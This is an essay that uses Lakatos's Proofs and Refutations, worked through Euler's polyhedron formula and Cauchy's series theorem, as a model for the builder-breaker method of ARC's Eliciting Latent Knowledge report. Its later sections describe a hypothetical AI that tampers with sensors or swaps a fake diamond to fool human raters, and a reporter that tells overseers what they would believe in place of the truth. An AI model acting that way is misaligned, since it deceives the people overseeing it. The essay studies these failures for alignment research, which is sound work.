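# Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations as a model for builder–breaker research in AI alignment

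## Lakatos's example: a theorem about polyhedra, its proof and its counterexamples

*Proofs and Refutations* (1976), by the Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos, is a dialogue in which a teacher and his pupils improve a theorem of geometry by attacking it. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often have to judge a proposal before anyone can test it, sometimes because the system it concerns does not exist yet. Lakatos described how a field can improve its ideas by argument, using counterexamples for much of what other fields do with experiments. Whether his description can serve as a model for alignment research depends on the details of the example, which requires only school geometry.

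### The book and its target

Lakatos fled Hungary after Soviet forces crushed the 1956 uprising, and wrote the first version of *Proofs and Refutations* at King's College, Cambridge, in 1958–59. He read it to Karl Popper's seminar in London in March 1959, reworked it for his doctoral thesis, and published a revised version as four articles in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1963 and 1964. He kept putting off the book because he hoped to improve it, and died in February 1974 before finishing it. His former students John Worrall and Elie Zahar published it in 1976. They added three pieces from the thesis: another proof of the polyhedra theorem, a second case study, about infinite series, and an essay on how mathematicians present and teach their results. Mathematicians who had read the articles often suspected that Lakatos's method might suit polyhedra, which anyone can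 picture, but not "real" mathematics. The editors hoped the first two additions would settle that doubt.

Lakatos dedicated the articles to Popper and to the mathematician George Pólya. Pólya had revived the study of heuristic, the rules of thumb by which people find proofs, and he also suggested the polyhedron theorem as a case study, according to Currie's *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics* (1979). Lakatos took from Popper the picture of science as a series of bold guesses that survive or fall under attempts to refute them, and applied it to mathematics, which Popper had exempted. The title *Proofs and Refutations* plays on Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations* (*Imre Lakatos*, *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2016).

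In the first article, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), Lakatos argued against formalism, by which he meant the school that identifies mathematics with formal systems, which have fixed axioms, fixed rules and proofs that a machine could check. He objected that this view leaves mathematics without a proper history, because hardly anything mathematicians did before they had formal systems would count as mathematics. Newton's calculus, for example, would count only once modern logicians had formalized it. He also objected that inside a formal system one can make discoveries only by following a mechanical procedure or by luck, whereas he thought working mathematicians guess, try to prove the guess, run into problems and change the guess. He set out to show that informal mathematics grows by this "incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism", and that the process has a logic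 one can study.

The pupils, who are named after Greek letters, work through well over a century of real argument in a few lessons. Lakatos called the result "rationally reconstructed" history and put the actual names and dates in the footnotes.

### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. V, E and F stand for its numbers of corners (vertices), edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid on a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750 while looking for a way to classify polyhedra, and tested it on prisms, pyramids and other solids. The class begins with the same conjecture, that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron.

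The Teacher then offers a proof based on an idea from the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. It is a thought experiment in three steps, which a cube is enough to illustrate.

1. Imagine the polyhedron hollow, with a skin of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Edges may bend, but none disappears, and neither does any corner. Only one face has gone, so the solid's total is 2 exactly when the flat network's total is 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
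2. Draw diagonals until every face in the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares take five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and in both cases the total does not change. On the cube, nine removals leave a single triangle, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

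The total is 1 at the end and never changed on the way, so it was 1 for the flat network and 2 for the solid.

Each step assumes an auxiliary statement, which mathematicians call a lemma. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) states all three. The flattening lemma is that any polyhedron with one face removed can be stretched flat. The triangulation lemma is that every new edge makes a new face. The removal lemma is that a triangle can leave the network only in the two ways described, and that one triangle remains at the end.

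In the dialogue, the pupils Alpha, Beta and Gamma doubt one lemma each, and the Teacher cheerfully admits he is not sure of any of them. He uses "proof" to mean a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into smaller conjectures, so critics now have at least three targets instead of one. Real mathematicians were slower to doubt. Lakatos remarks that these questions did not occur to Cauchy, and in 1890, more than seventy years after counterexamples first appeared in print, the geometer E. de Jonquières was still writing that Cauchy's proof should have ended all indecision.

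### Counterexamples to a step of the proof

The Teacher introduces two terms at this point. A *local counterexample* refutes a lemma and a *global counterexample* refutes the conjecture, so one counterexample can be both.

Gamma offers a counterexample that is only local, meaning that it refutes a step in the proof but not the theorem. He takes the cube's flat network of ten triangles and removes one from the middle. This removes a face but no edges or corners, because those also belong to neighbouring triangles. The total drops from 1 to 8 − 17 + 9 = 0, so the removal lemma is false, although the formula still holds for the cube.

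The Teacher repairs the lemma by allowing only *boundary* triangles to be removed. Gamma finds an order of removal for which the repaired lemma fails. The eighth triangle to be removed is on the boundary by then, but it is the only thing connecting the last two. Removing it takes away two edges, one face and no corners, leaving two separate triangles with a total of 6 − 6 + 2 = 2. The Teacher then weakens the lemma again, claiming only that *some* order of removal keeps the total fixed until the last triangle.

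Another pupil, Kappa, objects that the thought experiment now lacks instructions. At first one could remove the triangles in any order, but now one must follow a right order that nobody has described or shown to exist. The objection is fair. In a later footnote Lakatos credits the first proof that a right order exists, for polyhedra that pass the flattening step, to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy. Small repairs can also be hard to see. Euler gave up a proof of his own over a similar gap, which the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier later closed with what he called a "trifling observation".

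### Counterexamples to the theorem

The class also finds many counterexamples to the theorem itself, which are more serious. Lakatos gives full counts for the star polyhedron, the crested cube and the cylinder. He gives only totals for the others, so their separate figures come from counting corners, edges and faces.

| Solid | V − E + F | Lemma that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic hole inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Flattening |
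| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Flattening |
| Two tetrahedra sharing a corner | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | Flattening |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Flattening |
| Star polyhedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Flattening |
| Crested cube | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Triangulation |
| Cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | None of those stated |

The surface of the hollow cube consists of two separate cubes, one inside the other, and each contributes 2 to V − E + F. Removing a face from either cube leaves the other closed, so the whole surface cannot be stretched flat. Lhuilier came across this case in a friend's mineral collection, which included clear crystals with an opaque crystal inside. The twin tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) fail for much the same reason, since removing a face from one leaves the other closed.

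The picture frame has a tunnel through it, so a rubber frame inflates into a ring, like the inner tube of a tyre, whereas a rubber cube inflates into a ball. A ring with one face removed cannot be stretched flat, so the proof fails. The frame's total depends on how its faces are divided. With mitred corners, the front and back have four faces each and the total is 0. If the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, the total is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, because the tunnel lowers it by two and each ring-shaped face raises it by one. The formula then holds although the proof still fails, a case that Bağçe and Başkent also record.

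The crested cube isolates the effect of a ring-shaped face. It is a large cube with a smaller one standing in the middle of its top. It still stretches flat, but the top of the large cube is now a ring around the base of the small one, and cutting a ring in two takes two diagonals. The first adds an edge without adding a face, so the network's total falls from 2 to 1 during a step that should leave it unchanged. The proof still ends with one triangle and a total of 1, and so gives the wrong answer for the solid.

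Johannes Kepler described the star polyhedron in 1619 and called it an urchin. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Counted that way, its total is −6, which later topology assigns to a surface with four tunnels, since each tunnel lowers the total by two. Counting only the parts visible from outside gives 60 triangles, 90 edges and 32 corners, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. The urchin therefore refutes the theorem only if stars count as faces. Some polyhedra with star faces still have a total of 2. The great stellated dodecahedron also has twelve stars as faces, and Bressoud's *The Language of Mathematics* gives its count as 20 − 30 + 12 = 2.

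### The cylinder and the hidden assumption

All these solids, if accepted as polyhedra, break a stated lemma as well as the theorem, so we can tell which step of the proof is at fault. The cylinder, which has three faces (a top, a bottom and a curved side), two circular edges and no corners, breaks the theorem without breaking any stated lemma.

When Gamma first brings up the cylinder, Delta objects that an edge must have two corners, and when Gamma mentions it again in the second article, Beta calls it a joke. It returns in the third article, after the class has restricted the theorem to polyhedra that satisfy the flattening and triangulation lemmas. Now it is a problem for the theorem, because it appears to satisfy both. If the bottom is cut out, the rest stretches flat, with the curved side forming a ring around the top. The class has worded the triangulation lemma so that any diagonal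 must cut its face in two. A diagonal joins two corners, and the cylinder has no corners, so it has no diagonal that could fail the test. Gamma concludes that the lemma holds, in the sense that logicians call vacuously true.

Currie sets out what follows from such a case. If all the stated lemmas are true of it and the theorem is false of it, then the lemmas do not imply the theorem. The proof must rest on something that nobody wrote down, and the search is on for a missing lemma that the same case refutes. Under pressure, Alpha finds two:

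- Removing a face must always leave the network in one piece. If one cuts out the jacket instead of the bottom, the can's top and bottom fall apart.
- Every face that is not already a triangle must have at least one diagonal. Otherwise step 2 never starts, and step 3 has no triangles to remove.

Once either assumption is on the list, the cylinder is a local counterexample as well as a global one, and it falls outside the proof's stated scope.

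Alpha maintains that both assumptions had been there all along, because everybody took "stretched" to mean "stretched in one piece" and nobody bothers to write down the obvious. Gamma answers that before the cylinder appeared, Alpha could not have conceived that they might be false. Gamma's argument is stronger, because Alpha had earlier explained the flattening lemma by saying that the solid must inflate into a ball, which a cylinder does. In Lakatos's third article, the Teacher complains that Alpha expected a careful reading of the proof to reveal every assumption in it.

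Bressoud considers Euler's result essentially correct and attributes the counterexamples to an inadequate definition of "polyhedron". That seems right for the cylinder, which has a curved side, but it is harder to accept for the hollow cube, the picture frame and the crested cube. Adrien-Marie Legendre's geometry of 1794 defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by plane faces. All three fit that definition, so the theorem was false under a definition then in print. Even if everyone agreed to exclude the cylinder, it would still matter because it met every condition the class had written down, and nobody in the class knew that two conditions were missing until it appeared.

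## What to do with a counterexample: monster-barring, its alternatives and proof-generated concepts

The hollow cube leaves the class with a theorem, its proof and a counterexample, and the pupils disagree about which to give up. They try five responses in the first two articles, each with a defender who thinks the others are mistaken.

### Surrender and monster-barring

Gamma wants to surrender. He argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten would, so the class should scrap the conjecture and its proof and try something completely different. He is right that the theorem cannot cover all polyhedra if the hollow cube is one. But surrendering would discard a formula that works for every cube, prism and pyramid, without the class learning why it works for those and fails for the hollow cube. The Teacher gives up the conjecture but keeps the proof, remarking that Columbus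 never reached India but did find something interesting. Downing, in *Concepts, Methods, & Heuristics in Proofs and Refutations*, notes that most critics of surrender think Gamma gives up too soon on the conjecture, while the Teacher thinks he gives up too soon on the proof.

Delta refuses to give up anything. Since the class has proved the theorem, he argues that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. This is *monster-barring*, which means saving a claim by redefining its terms so that the counterexample no longer counts. Some other counterexample always satisfies the new definition, so the terms have to be redefined again. Gamma supplies the first definition below and Delta the rest, each of which adds to the one before.

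| Definition of "polyhedron" | Solid it excludes | Counterexample that still satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| A solid whose surface consists of polygons | None yet | Hollow cube |
| A surface made of polygons | Hollow cube (two surfaces) | Twin tetrahedra |
| Exactly two polygons meet at each edge, and one can get from any polygon to any other without passing through a corner | Twin tetrahedra | Star polyhedron |
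| The edges of a polygon meet only at its corners | Star polyhedron | Picture frame |
| Through any point in space, some plane cuts the solid in a single polygon | Picture frame | Cylinder |
| Every edge has two corners | Cylinder | Crested cube |

None of these definitions is foolish. August Möbius published the third in 1865 to exclude the twin tetrahedra, and some modern textbooks still print it without explaining its purpose. Alpha complains that Delta claims each time to be spelling out what "polyhedron" had always meant. He suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the argument for ever and leave nothing to investigate. Lakatos points out that Ludwig Schläfli came close to this in 1852, when he rejected the star polyhedron as not genuine because it failed the formula. Delta's definitions can also exclude too much. De Jonquières devised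 the fifth to exclude the picture frame, but Lakatos observes that it also excludes some dented solids that would inflate into a ball.

### Exception-barring and monster-adjustment

In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)* (1963), Beta accepts the counterexamples but prefers to call them exceptions. *Exception-barring* saves a claim by restricting it to a domain thought safe, without using the proof to find that domain. At first, Beta excludes solids piecemeal. The hollow cube has a cavity and the frame has a tunnel, so he claims the formula for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and says he is sure. When the Teacher mentions the twin tetrahedra, Beta adds "multiple structure" to his list, but the crested cube has none of the three features and later refutes that version too. The mathematician Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, made the same mistake in 1812–13. They were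 confident that they had listed every exception, but they had missed the twin tetrahedra, which nobody noticed for another twenty years.

Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, holes or tunnels. This is safer, but it leaves out many solids that obey the formula. An L-shaped block is not convex, yet it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Beta also cannot explain what convexity has to do with the formula, because he chose it by looking at the solids and barely looked at the proof. The Teacher accepts such a restriction as a first step, as long as somebody then checks whether the proof used it.

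Convexity has proved more useful than the dialogue suggests. Paulson (2025), in *The concept of definition*, points out that Euler's formula can be extended to solids with holes, but that modern treatments prefer to extend it to higher dimensions, where the objects must be convex. Anyone who wants that extension has a good reason to keep the convexity restriction that Beta chose out of caution.

Rho's method, *monster-adjustment*, reinterprets the counterexample until it becomes an example. Alpha counts twelve stars as the faces of the star polyhedron, but Rho counts only the triangles visible from outside, which brings the total to 2. The method also works on the crested cube. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen argued that such solids have hidden edges. Counting two of these, from the base of the small cube to the rim of the large one, splits the ring-shaped face in two and makes the total 16 −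 26 + 12 = 2.

The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but Rho's only reason for preferring his count is that it saves the formula. Alpha accepts both counts of the star polyhedron and points out that one of them still refutes the theorem. Rho's count also hides the fact that the triangles lie in groups of five in a common plane and belong to twelve identical regular faces. Some mathematicians changed how they counted without admitting it. Louis Poinsot, for example, showed in 1809 that some star polyhedra break the formula. In 1858 he declared it true of every polyhedron, including star polyhedra, after remarking that one could reduce the whole subject to solids with triangular faces.

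### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher agrees with Beta that the original theorem is false and needs a restriction, but he looks for the restriction in the proof. *Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame breaks the flattening lemma, so the Teacher calls a polyhedron *simple* if one can remove a face and stretch the rest flat, and he claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. Although he took this condition from the picture frame, it also excludes the hollow cube, the twin tetrahedra and the star polyhedron. The L-shaped block, which Beta's restriction had excluded, is simple, so the theorem covers it again.

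The crested cube is also simple, however, and its total is 3. Beta guesses that the next condition should be that all faces are triangles, which would exclude the crested cube but also the ordinary cube. The Teacher goes back to the proof and finds the assumption that failed, which was that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. He calls faces with this property *simply-connected*. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply-connected faces.

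Lakatos prefers this method because it gives a reason for choosing one condition over another. Many conditions would exclude a given counterexample. In the third article, Gamma proposes that any of them will do, and Lambda replies that "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then exclude the cylinder. It would also exclude the cube, which has 12. Lambda says a new lemma must fit the spirit of the thought experiment. This requirement rules out the absurd cases, but deciding what fits the spirit of a proof takes judgement. Gamma protests that the requirement makes mathematics depend on psychology.

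The method has two other costs. The theorem gets longer with every repair, and Alpha fears that the process will never end. Mathematicians usually hide the length in their definitions: Lakatos found that the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took 45 lines to define an ordinary polyhedron. The improved theorem also has nothing to offer about the solids it excludes. Currie asks whether the aim was to find out where the original formula holds or to find a relation that covers every polyhedron. If it was the second, he suggests adding a quantity that is zero in the original cases. For a solid with a single connected surface and at most one hole in any face, that gives

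V − E + F = 2 − 2T + R,

where T is the number of tunnels and R the number of ring-shaped faces. The mitred picture frame has T = 1 and R = 0, which gives 0. The crested cube has T = 0 and R = 1, which gives 3. Both solids have turned from exceptions into examples.

### Proof-generated concepts

"Simple polyhedron" is a *proof-generated concept*, one defined by what a proof turned out to require. Someone sorting crystals would have had no use for it, but it matters here because Cauchy's proof begins by flattening the solid.

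Pi, a pupil in the fourth article, shows that the concept is wider than "polyhedron" as well as narrower. Cauchy's proof works on a globe with a political map drawn on it, if the countries and seas are treated as faces and none of them forms a ring. No geometer before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron, and Cauchy did not see that his proof covered such things, because he pictured a rigid surface rather than a rubber one. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could be bent, and in 1861 Arthur Cayley allowed curved edges as well. In fifty years a theorem about crystals had become one about stretchable surfaces. Other proofs led to other concepts. Gergonne's moved the theorem into projective geometry, and Henri Poincaré's moved it into algebraic topology.

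Pi also defends Delta better than Delta defended himself. When Euler made his conjecture, people used "polyhedron" for solids that were convex or only slightly dented, and the formula was true of all of them. Legendre's broad definition included the hollow cube and the picture frame, but Pi argues that Legendre never meant it to. On this view, Delta kept the old meaning and his opponents stretched it. Gamma concedes this, which clears Delta of the charge of quietly changing his position, but replies that the class refuted the conjecture in a more interesting interpretation than Delta had imagined. Gamma seems right, because somebody who sticks to the old meaning has a true theorem but never finds out which features of those solids it depends on.

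Currie points out that, with enough determination, one could define corners, edges and faces for continuous functions and start classifying those functions as polyhedra. His best test for how far to stretch a concept is whether the stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, though he admits that this is hardly satisfactory. The concept of a "simple polyhedron" passes this test easily. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, agrees that the search for the formula's true domain ended at something worth naming, the polyhedra whose surface one can deform into a sphere.

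### Cauchy's theorem on continuous functions

Lakatos's second case comes from analysis, the theory behind calculus. A continuous function is, roughly, one whose graph has no jumps. The sum of finitely many continuous functions is always continuous. Cauchy claimed in 1821 that the sum of an infinite series of continuous functions is also continuous, provided the series converges, meaning that at each point the running totals approach a definite value.

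In modern notation, his argument splits the sum s(x) into the total of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and a remainder, rₙ(x). Moving a small distance h away from x changes the sum by

s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x).

The part in square brackets is small when h is small, because sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions. The two remainders are small when n is large, because the series converges. The sum therefore changes only slightly and has no jumps.

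The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel noted a counterexample in 1826:

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

This is a Fourier series, a sum of waves of the kind that Joseph Fourier used to study heat. Every term is continuous, but the sum jumps at π. Between −π and π the sum is φ/2, so it approaches π/2 as φ approaches π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and just beyond π it is close to −π/2.

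On Lakatos's reading, which Currie sets out, Abel responded by exception-barring. He proposed restricting theorems of this kind to power series, which have the form a + bx + cx² + …. This is safe but, like Beta's retreat to convex solids, it leaves out many cases where the theorem holds. For example, sin φ + ¼ sin 2φ + ⅑ sin 3φ + … is not a power series, yet its sum is continuous.

In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to the proof and found the hidden lemma. Cauchy's argument works only if a single n makes the remainder small at x and at every nearby point. Convergence guarantees only that each point has its own n, and in Abel's series the required n grows without limit as φ approaches π. After 10 terms, the running total is about 0.6 too low at φ = π − 0.1. After 100 terms, the error there is less than 0.1, but the total is about 0.6 too low at φ = π − 0.01. However many terms one adds, the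 total is still far off at some point near π.

The missing condition is *uniform convergence*. A series converges uniformly on an interval if, for every margin of error, there is a single n after which the remainder stays within that margin at every point of the interval. With this condition added to the theorem, Cauchy's argument works. Lakatos credits Seidel with first stating the general rule that, given a counterexample to a theorem, one should search the proof for a lemma it refutes. He attributes the two-decade delay to Cauchy and Abel treating proofs and exceptions as separate matters, so that an exception gave them no reason to reread the proof.

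Lakatos later changed his mind about this case. Currie reports that in the essay *Cauchy and the Continuum*, Lakatos argued that Cauchy had made no mistake in the usual sense. On this account, Cauchy was working with an older theory of the number line, going back to Leibniz, in which his theorem was true and the Fourier series did not refute it. If so, Seidel mainly reinterpreted Cauchy's proof within a newer theory, rather than finding a gap in it. Uniform convergence would still have come from a close reading of the proof, but the change of theory would explain much of what Lakatos first attributed to the counterexample.

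### Objections to Lakatos's account

Corfield's main objection is that Lakatos treats proofs and refutations as the way mathematical concepts change, when concepts also change in other ways. Mathematicians had been arguing on the blog where Corfield was writing about how best to generalise the idea of a smooth space, and he thought that describing those discussions as a series of proofs and counterexamples would not do them justice. He also quotes Yuri Manin's account of a cycle that requires no refutation. Mathematicians put a geometric picture into symbols and work out what follows, which improves their intuition until the symbols no longer seem to capture the picture, and then they start again.

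Corfield also finds the history odd, and asks what mathematicians were doing before the 1840s if the method dates from then, and how concepts change once a theory has fixed axioms. Currie partly answers the first question by pointing out that Lakatos connected his method with an older one that the Greeks called analysis and synthesis. In the older method, one deduces consequences from a conjecture until one reaches something known to be true, and then tries to reverse the steps. This can help to prove a true conjecture but doesn't show how to repair a false one. On the second question, Lakatos never claimed that every proof improves a theorem. The Teacher warns that this happens mainly in young, growing theories and may not happen in mature ones. This restriction makes the account more believable, but it also means that the account covers less of mathematics.

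Larvor raised a more basic problem in *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?*, first given as a talk in 1999. He wrote that refutations are rare in mathematics generally and "almost non-existent" in twentieth-century mathematics. Lakatos can partly answer this by counting "heuristic" counterexamples, which do not contradict a theorem but show that it is less general or explanatory than it could be. Larvor thinks this stretches the idea of refutation a long way. He also mentions the common complaint that no other theorem developed quite as Euler's did, but does not try to settle whether it is fair.

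Counterexamples are not rare in the newest mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released one of its models' results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of them, or 21%, were counterexamples. That is far from "almost non-existent", but an AI model found these counterexamples well after the period Larvor was describing, so they cannot settle how often twentieth-century mathematicians met refutations.

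Even frequent counterexamples would not make Lakatos's pattern common, because one can settle a conjecture negatively without changing any concept. His pattern needs a proof that people have accepted, so that there is a faulty step to find, and it helps if people can still argue about what the terms mean. An open problem has no accepted proof, and its terms usually have exact definitions already. Another of Euler's conjectures implied that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

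27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The conjecture was false, and nobody tried to rescue it by arguing that 144⁵ was not a genuine fifth power. The conjecture also had no proof in which to look for a hidden lemma.

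## The builder–breaker method in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

Alignment researchers also attack one another's proposals with counterexamples, although they usually propose ways of training an AI model rather than theorems. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this practice into a game between a builder and a breaker, and much of the report consists of rounds of the game. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, published the report.

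### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

The Eliciting Latent Knowledge report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model rates highly.

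Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. They could rate a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, as highly as one that stops a thief. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than a powerful system could find ways around them.

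The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. If people could ask whether the diamond was still in the room and get a truthful answer, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

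Developers would train a *reporter*, an added part of the system, to answer questions about what the predictor knows. The reporter can read the predictor's internal calculations and could use them in two very different ways.

A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's internal representation of the world. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and works out which of those descriptions fits. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer, even if it is wrong. If a convincing fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

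### The rules of the game

A round has up to five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the world and the AI might be, in which the strategy could fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the case is implausible, or ask for more detail and look for a contradiction.

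If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find a strategy that nobody could break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. Failing that, they hoped to find a test case that defeated every strategy and made them doubt that a solution exists.

A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. The fake diamond qualifies because a predictor that foresees the swap must represent that the real diamond is gone. Excluding borderline cases let the researchers work without a definition of knowledge, which they admitted they lacked. Every strategy they had considered still failed in cases where they had little doubt that the model knew its answer was wrong.

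The breaker can use a test case without showing that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues usually describe both the predictor's and the human's picture of the world as Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. They do not expect a real model to be this simple, but one could be, so they reject any strategy that would fail in that case, "regardless of how likely that is".

Christiano (2021) had explained his reasons for this worst-case rule earlier that year in *My research methodology*. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, so researchers can get through ideas quickly. They can also use very simple test cases, since a strategy meant to work everywhere must work there too. Because nobody knows what future AI will look like, a strategy that has survived many imagined failures has a better chance of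 surviving the real ones. Christiano put the chance of finding such a strategy at 25–50%. He also thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights, leaving everything to experiments.

The rule excludes some stories. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in minute physical detail, without an explicit link to the concepts people use. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the AI's own computer is part of the world it would have to simulate. A weaker version of the story remained plausible, since the AI could still rely on concepts alien to people. In the comments, Christiano wrote that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible, which puts the burden of proof on the builder.

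He conceded that computer scientists have a firmer version of the rule, because they can completely specify the network on which an algorithm runs slowly. Nobody can specify a whole world, so a builder and a breaker may disagree about whether a case is possible and have no calculation to settle it.

### Three rounds

The obvious strategy is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. People could label videos of the vault while a weak AI operates it, since they would easily notice any tampering. The builder hopes that the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI acts in ways that people can't understand.

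The breaker's counterexample is the human simulator, a reporter that copies people's beliefs. People know the right answer to every training question, so the human simulator scores exactly as well as a reporter that tells the truth. If any labels were mistaken, the human simulator would score better, because it would copy the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only after training, when the stronger AI finds a way of tampering that fools people. The builder therefore needs either labels that a human simulator would get wrong or a way to tell the reporters apart without labels.

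**Giving people a better understanding.** To get correct labels for videos that would fool an observer, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others watching. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the video correctly, and a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong. The breaker replies with a more diligent human simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses. It passes training and fails only when the tampering relies on something that no person understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

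The builder could then improve people's understanding with AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues granted that the assistants would be honest, and based their counterexample on computing power. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network, may find patterns with far less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds might take much less computation to train than one that explains why it folds that way. ARC wanted a solution that needed only a little more computing power than training the unsafe system. Within that limit, the assistants might never teach people everything that the predictor had learned. A human simulator would still pass by imitating the best-informed people that the assistants could produce within the limit.

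Even if people adopted whatever picture of the world gave the best predictions, that picture might contain nothing they recognised as a diamond. They could then use it to predict videos but not to label them. Each improvement in the labels had forced the breaker to imagine a better-informed human simulator, but none had ruled out human simulators altogether. The remaining problem was to work out which parts of a model's picture of the world correspond to the things people care about. ARC called this *ontology identification*. Christiano and colleagues considered it a crucial part of ELK but were very unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

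**Penalising the wrong reporter.** The other option is to look inside the reporter and penalise something that only human simulators do. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, but a direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and theirs. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the direct translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human model stays the same size while the mapping grows, so eventually imitating a person would be simpler. For example, to count the people in a room, the direct translator might have to translate from physical fields to atoms, then to molecules and solid bodies.

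A penalty on computation time does better, because the human simulator must reason from the video while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up can also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables. For this counterexample to work, the breaker has to assume that the training questions never demand hard reasoning from the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that would, and they thought this counterexample left more hope than any previous one.

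Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers penalising reporters that rely on the predicted video. A direct translator should not need the video, because the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by answering as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and in this case it answers that the diamond is safe while the theft is still uncertain.

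The researchers were still fairly optimistic after these failures. They had thought at first that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favoured the direct translator, and several of their penalties seemed to do so in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest and ARC's later research

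In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder, offering up to $50,000 for a proposal. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a proposal could win without being a full solution if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC listed nine features that a difficult test case could combine, including an arbitrarily large predictor and tampering that no later action would reveal.

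According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

Sam Marks, for example, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, so a direct translator describes them in nearly the same way, but a human simulator switches from reporting a theft to saying that all is well. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the world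 in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

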